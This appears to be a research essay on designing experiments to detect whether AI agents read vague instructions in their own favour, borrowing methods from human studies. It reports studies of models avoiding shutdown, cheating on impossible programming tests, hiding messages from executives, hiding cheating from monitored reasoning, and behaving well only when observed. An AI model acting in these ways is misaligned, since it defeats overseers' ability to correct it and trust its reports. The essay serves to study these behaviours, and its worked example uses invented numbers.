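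People in an experiment draw on their memories and what they know about their local shops, which stay the same when the experimenter changes a price. A model has to fill in the rest of the situation from the prompt, so changing one detail can also change its other assumptions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, describes the same difficulty.

Gui and Toubia made their simulations more accurate by telling the model how the experiment works, including that the price varies. This remedy is less suitable for testing motives, because an agent told that its score is part of an experiment also learns that it is being tested. Stating the user's wishes in the prompt would not work either, because it would remove the ambiguity the test depends on.

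It might help to vary the no-stake control by keeping the scoring rule in the prompt but applying it to another agent. Researchers would tell the agent being tested that another agent will do the work and receive the score, then ask it what the user means by "clean up". If it favours deletion equally often whether the score is its own or the other agent's, it is probably treating the rule as a clue to what the user means. If it favours deletion more often when the score is its own, the clue cannot explain the difference. This control is imperfect too, because the agent might side with another agent in its own position, as Konow's dictators may have done with strangers who resembled them.

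### What clear instructions can and can't show

A common way to check for an honest misunderstanding is to make the instructions clearer. In one set of experiments, researchers warned models that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks, and some models interfered with the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work. When they said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", the figure fell to 2%. In a follow-up by another team, three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown when they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

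In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a similar drop in cheating. They gave models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt. When instructed to stop and explain any flawed tests instead of writing code to get past them, it cheated 1% of the time.

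These models may have misunderstood the vague instruction, or they may have exploited its ambiguity, as moral wiggle room predicts. Under either explanation, they should behave well once the ambiguity is gone. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the instruction vague and remove any stake the models have in how they interpret it.

Clearer instructions are still useful in practice, because they reduce the behaviour whatever its cause. That reduction is also good evidence against a third possibility, that the model would pursue its goal however plainly the user objected.

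### Does the pattern hold across tasks?

A disposition should show up in more than one task. With the strict prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of a set of impossible tasks involving large software projects, but on 2.9% of a set involving short puzzles. The two sets also gave the model different tools, so the tasks alone may not explain the difference. Still, results from only one set would give a very misleading estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats.

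Such variation does not rule out a disposition, since people's use of excuses also varies widely between studies. The agent would still have one if the stake shifted its reading in the same direction in most tasks, even by different amounts.

Järviniemi and colleagues found this kind of consistency for goals. They put 23 models in 11 scenarios that gave them a chance to do something humans would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. Giving a model a goal, or making its values conflict with those of the people around it, usually increased misbehaviour. Of the clear effects, 92% were increases.

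But a consistent pattern can have an innocent explanation. In one of those scenarios, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. The newest Claude models almost always complied when there was no conflict of values, and often failed to when there was one. In the transcripts, they were often asking the user for clarification. This counted as misbehaviour because the matter was urgent, but checking with the user is a sensible response to a conflict. An agent that did so whenever values conflicted would be consistent without being self-serving.

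In the same study, the models misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehaviour would work. This suggests that they weren't mainly calculating what they could gain, since a self-interested agent should misbehave more when doing so will achieve something. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may not have noticed whether the misbehaviour would work, because this detail was often less prominent in the scenarios than the conflicts and threats.

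Tasks can also seem more different than they are. In all five fields in Tafveez's study of safety evidence, from healthcare to fraud detection, Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the evidence most often and o3 least often. This suggests stable habits, but they may depend on the template, since every scenario used the same one, with the same points and options. A stronger test would combine tasks with little in common, such as cleaning a database, interpreting an expense policy and summarising a contract.

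### A worked example: the unread file

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The company again asks the agent to clean up a database, but this time the user has explained in a file whether deleting incomplete records is acceptable. The agent knows about the file and can open it without penalty. In half of the runs, the user is happy for the agent to delete the records, and in the other half she needs them.

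In one version, deleting the records raises the agent's score. In the other, the no-stake control, the agent gets the same score whether it deletes the records or fills the gaps. The researchers run each version 400 times.

| | Runs | File unread |
|---|---|---|
| **Deleting raises the agent's score** | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| **Deleting does not affect the score** | 400 | 180 (45%) |

The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is:

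√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 8 to 22 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 15-point difference is due to the stake and accounts for a quarter of the unread files, a share within the range that Exley and Kessler found for people.

The other 45 points are not evidence of a motive, because the agent left the file unread that often when it had nothing to gain. It may have assumed it already understood the request, or not considered the file at all. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes experiments in which agents came across the solution to their task and often didn't use it. On one set of programming tasks, in more than 96% of the cases where an agent ignored a solution it had found, its reasoning never mentioned the solution. Most of the unread files have nothing to do with the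 score, but an observer who saw only the 60% might wrongly conclude that the agent was usually avoiding the truth.

The 15 points also don't show that the agent wanted an excuse. Like a purely selfish person, an agent that cares only about its score may look more often when it has no stake, because the file is then of some use to it. To find out how much of the effect this could explain, the researchers could put the user's wishes directly in the prompt. Suppose they do this in another 400 runs, still offering the higher score for deletion, and the agent deletes records it knows she needs in 10% of them. Indifference to her needs could then account for up to 10 of the 15 points. The remaining 5 points would have an interval of about −2 to 12, so they wouldn't show that the agent was avoiding the file for any other reason.

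The higher score might also make the agent more confident that the user approves of deletion, and so less likely to check. The researchers could test for this by running the version in which another agent receives the score.

The interval of 8 to 22 points covers only the randomness between runs of the same two prompts, and running those prompts thousands of times would not show how much the effect varies between tasks. To learn about database work in general, the researchers should spread the runs over different tasks and wordings. Suppose they use 20 tasks, with 20 runs of each version per task, and the true effect of the stake varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect might still be 15 points, but the interval would widen to about 4 to 26.

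### What may not carry over from people

People may avoid information to protect their self-image, but nothing so far shows that a language model has one. Developers may have trained a model to describe itself as honest and helpful, but that does not mean it makes choices to keep the description true.

Training could produce the same behaviour even if a model has no self-image. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards and penalties teach a model only that it will be penalised when somebody notices a violation. In their example, an agent negotiating a deal must not disclose private messages. If disclosure is the only way to close the deal and nobody notices it, a version that discloses the messages earns more reward than one that never does. Training will then favour the version that complies only when it would be caught. *Norms at a Price*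 (2026), an earlier version of the argument, adds that repeated rounds of training remove the violations that developers catch and keep those they miss.

The same reasoning applies to violations that a grader notices but finds arguable. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 10 points in training, but the agent loses 30 if the grader decides that the shortcut broke the user's instructions. The grader penalises 90% of clear violations but only 20% of arguable ones. The table shows the agent's average gain from taking the shortcut.

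| | Shortcut earns 10 points | Shortcut earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear violation** | 10 − 27 = −17 | −27 |
| **Arguable violation** | 10 − 6 = +4 | −6 |

Interpreting instructions self-servingly is rewarded in training only when the model has something to gain and the instructions are open to argument. A model trained this way would learn to follow clear instructions but interpret vague ones in its own favour when it had a stake in the outcome. This behaviour would resemble moral wiggle room in people, but the model could learn it without having a self-image. Even honest graders could teach it by giving the model the benefit of the doubt.

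Baum and colleagues argue that training favours this behaviour, but they don't claim that every model has learned it. Their argument is more plausible than theories in which models secretly plan against their developers, because it doesn't require models to have hidden goals.

Researchers might be able to tell the two explanations apart by changing whether the agent expects anyone to check its work. People who want to think well of themselves need an excuse even in private. An agent that had only learned to avoid penalties would need an excuse less when it thought no one would check, and might then delete records it knew the user needed.

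The difficulty is making the test look unmonitored to the agent. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, suggesting that humans would review the models' actions had no consistent effect on their behaviour. Oversight may not affect how the models behave, or the scenarios without that suggestion may also have looked monitored.

Baum and colleagues conclude that no behavioural test can show that a model complies when unobserved, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. This problem affects good results more than bad ones. If an agent leaves the file unread more often when it has a stake, recognising the test is not an obvious explanation, since a model that wanted to look good would have opened the file. If having a stake makes no difference, the agent may have no such tendency, or it may have recognised the test.

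Some models say they suspect a test. The newest Claude models did so most often among those whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read. A conflict of values in the scenario made models more likely to voice this suspicion, though it at most doubled the odds. The stake could therefore make a scenario look more like a test, and the two versions of the experiment would then differ in more than the stake. If models that suspect a test behave better, the comparison would understate the stake's effect.

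Models may also recognise the human experiments from their training data and imitate the participants, which is a good reason to use a database and a file instead of a dictator game. An agent may still recognise the idea behind an unfamiliar story. Even small details can matter. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models to write their reasoning between labels with various names, one label common in published safety tests slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable models.

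### What is easier with models

Researchers can repeat a task far more often with a model than with a person. By default the model has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't become more selfish with practice, but researchers have to clear any notes an agent keeps between tasks.

Researchers can also better estimate what the same decision maker would have done without the stake when they test an AI agent than when they test a person. They can save everything the agent has read and done up to the choice, change the sentence about the score to remove the stake, and let the agent continue from there. They still have to check whether rewording that sentence without removing the stake has the same effect.

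Testing AI systems makes it practical to vary many features of a scenario separately. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features independently, including threats to the model, the presence of a goal and the date, so they could estimate the effect of each one. They collected 628,653 responses, and a human experiment of that size would be extremely expensive.

Researchers can assign the stake at random in models they train themselves, which they cannot do with people's political loyalties. They could reward one copy of a model for short answers and another for long ones, then ask both to write a "suitable" summary. Both copies would see the same request, so its wording could not explain a difference in how they interpreted it. But random assignment doesn't fully separate a motive from a belief. A model rewarded for short answers may have learned that users like short answers, and would then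 be acting on an honest belief.

Experiments on AI systems can also go wrong in new ways. If a developer updates a model during an experiment, the researchers may unknowingly compare two different models. Running one model 800 times is more like observing one person 800 times than surveying 800 people. The runs can show how that model behaves, but they reveal little about its successor or models from other developers.

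### What the model's written reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which is a kind of evidence researchers rarely have with people. In the database example, the reasoning could show whether the agent noticed the file, considered the user's wishes, and suspected a test. If the reasoning never mentions the file, inattention becomes a more likely explanation. If the agent writes that opening the file might force it to give up a higher score, that is fairly strong evidence of avoidance.

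A model's failure to mention a factor is much weaker evidence, because the model may leave out what changed its choice. When Tafveez removed the cost of looking, the models mentioned the change in at least 97% of their explanations. When it presented the evidence as a named report instead of scattered records, they mentioned that change in only 20–68%. Numbers may be easier for models to mention than a change in presentation.

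Training can also affect how a model explains its choices. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model when its reasoning showed that it was cheating. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it. If graders prefer explanations that sound considerate, a model may learn to write them regardless of what causes its choices.

Even an accurate record of an agent's reasoning might not help, because biased reasoning can look like ordinary reasoning. The agent might write that "clean up" usually means removing bad data, and that incomplete records are bad data, so it should delete them. It may have followed those steps, but under a different scoring rule it might have found equally good reasons to keep the records. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, biased reasoning misled a capable monitoring model in at most two of about 60 cases, but that monitor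 had a list of principles to check the answer against. When an instruction is ambiguous, both readings are defensible, and even a capable monitor may find nothing wrong with the argument.

The agent's reasoning is more useful as a source of explanations to test. If the agent writes that it skipped the file because the request was clear, researchers can make the request less clear and see whether it opens the file more often. If it does so only when its score is the same whether or not it opens the file, the request's clarity was not the whole reason it skipped the file.
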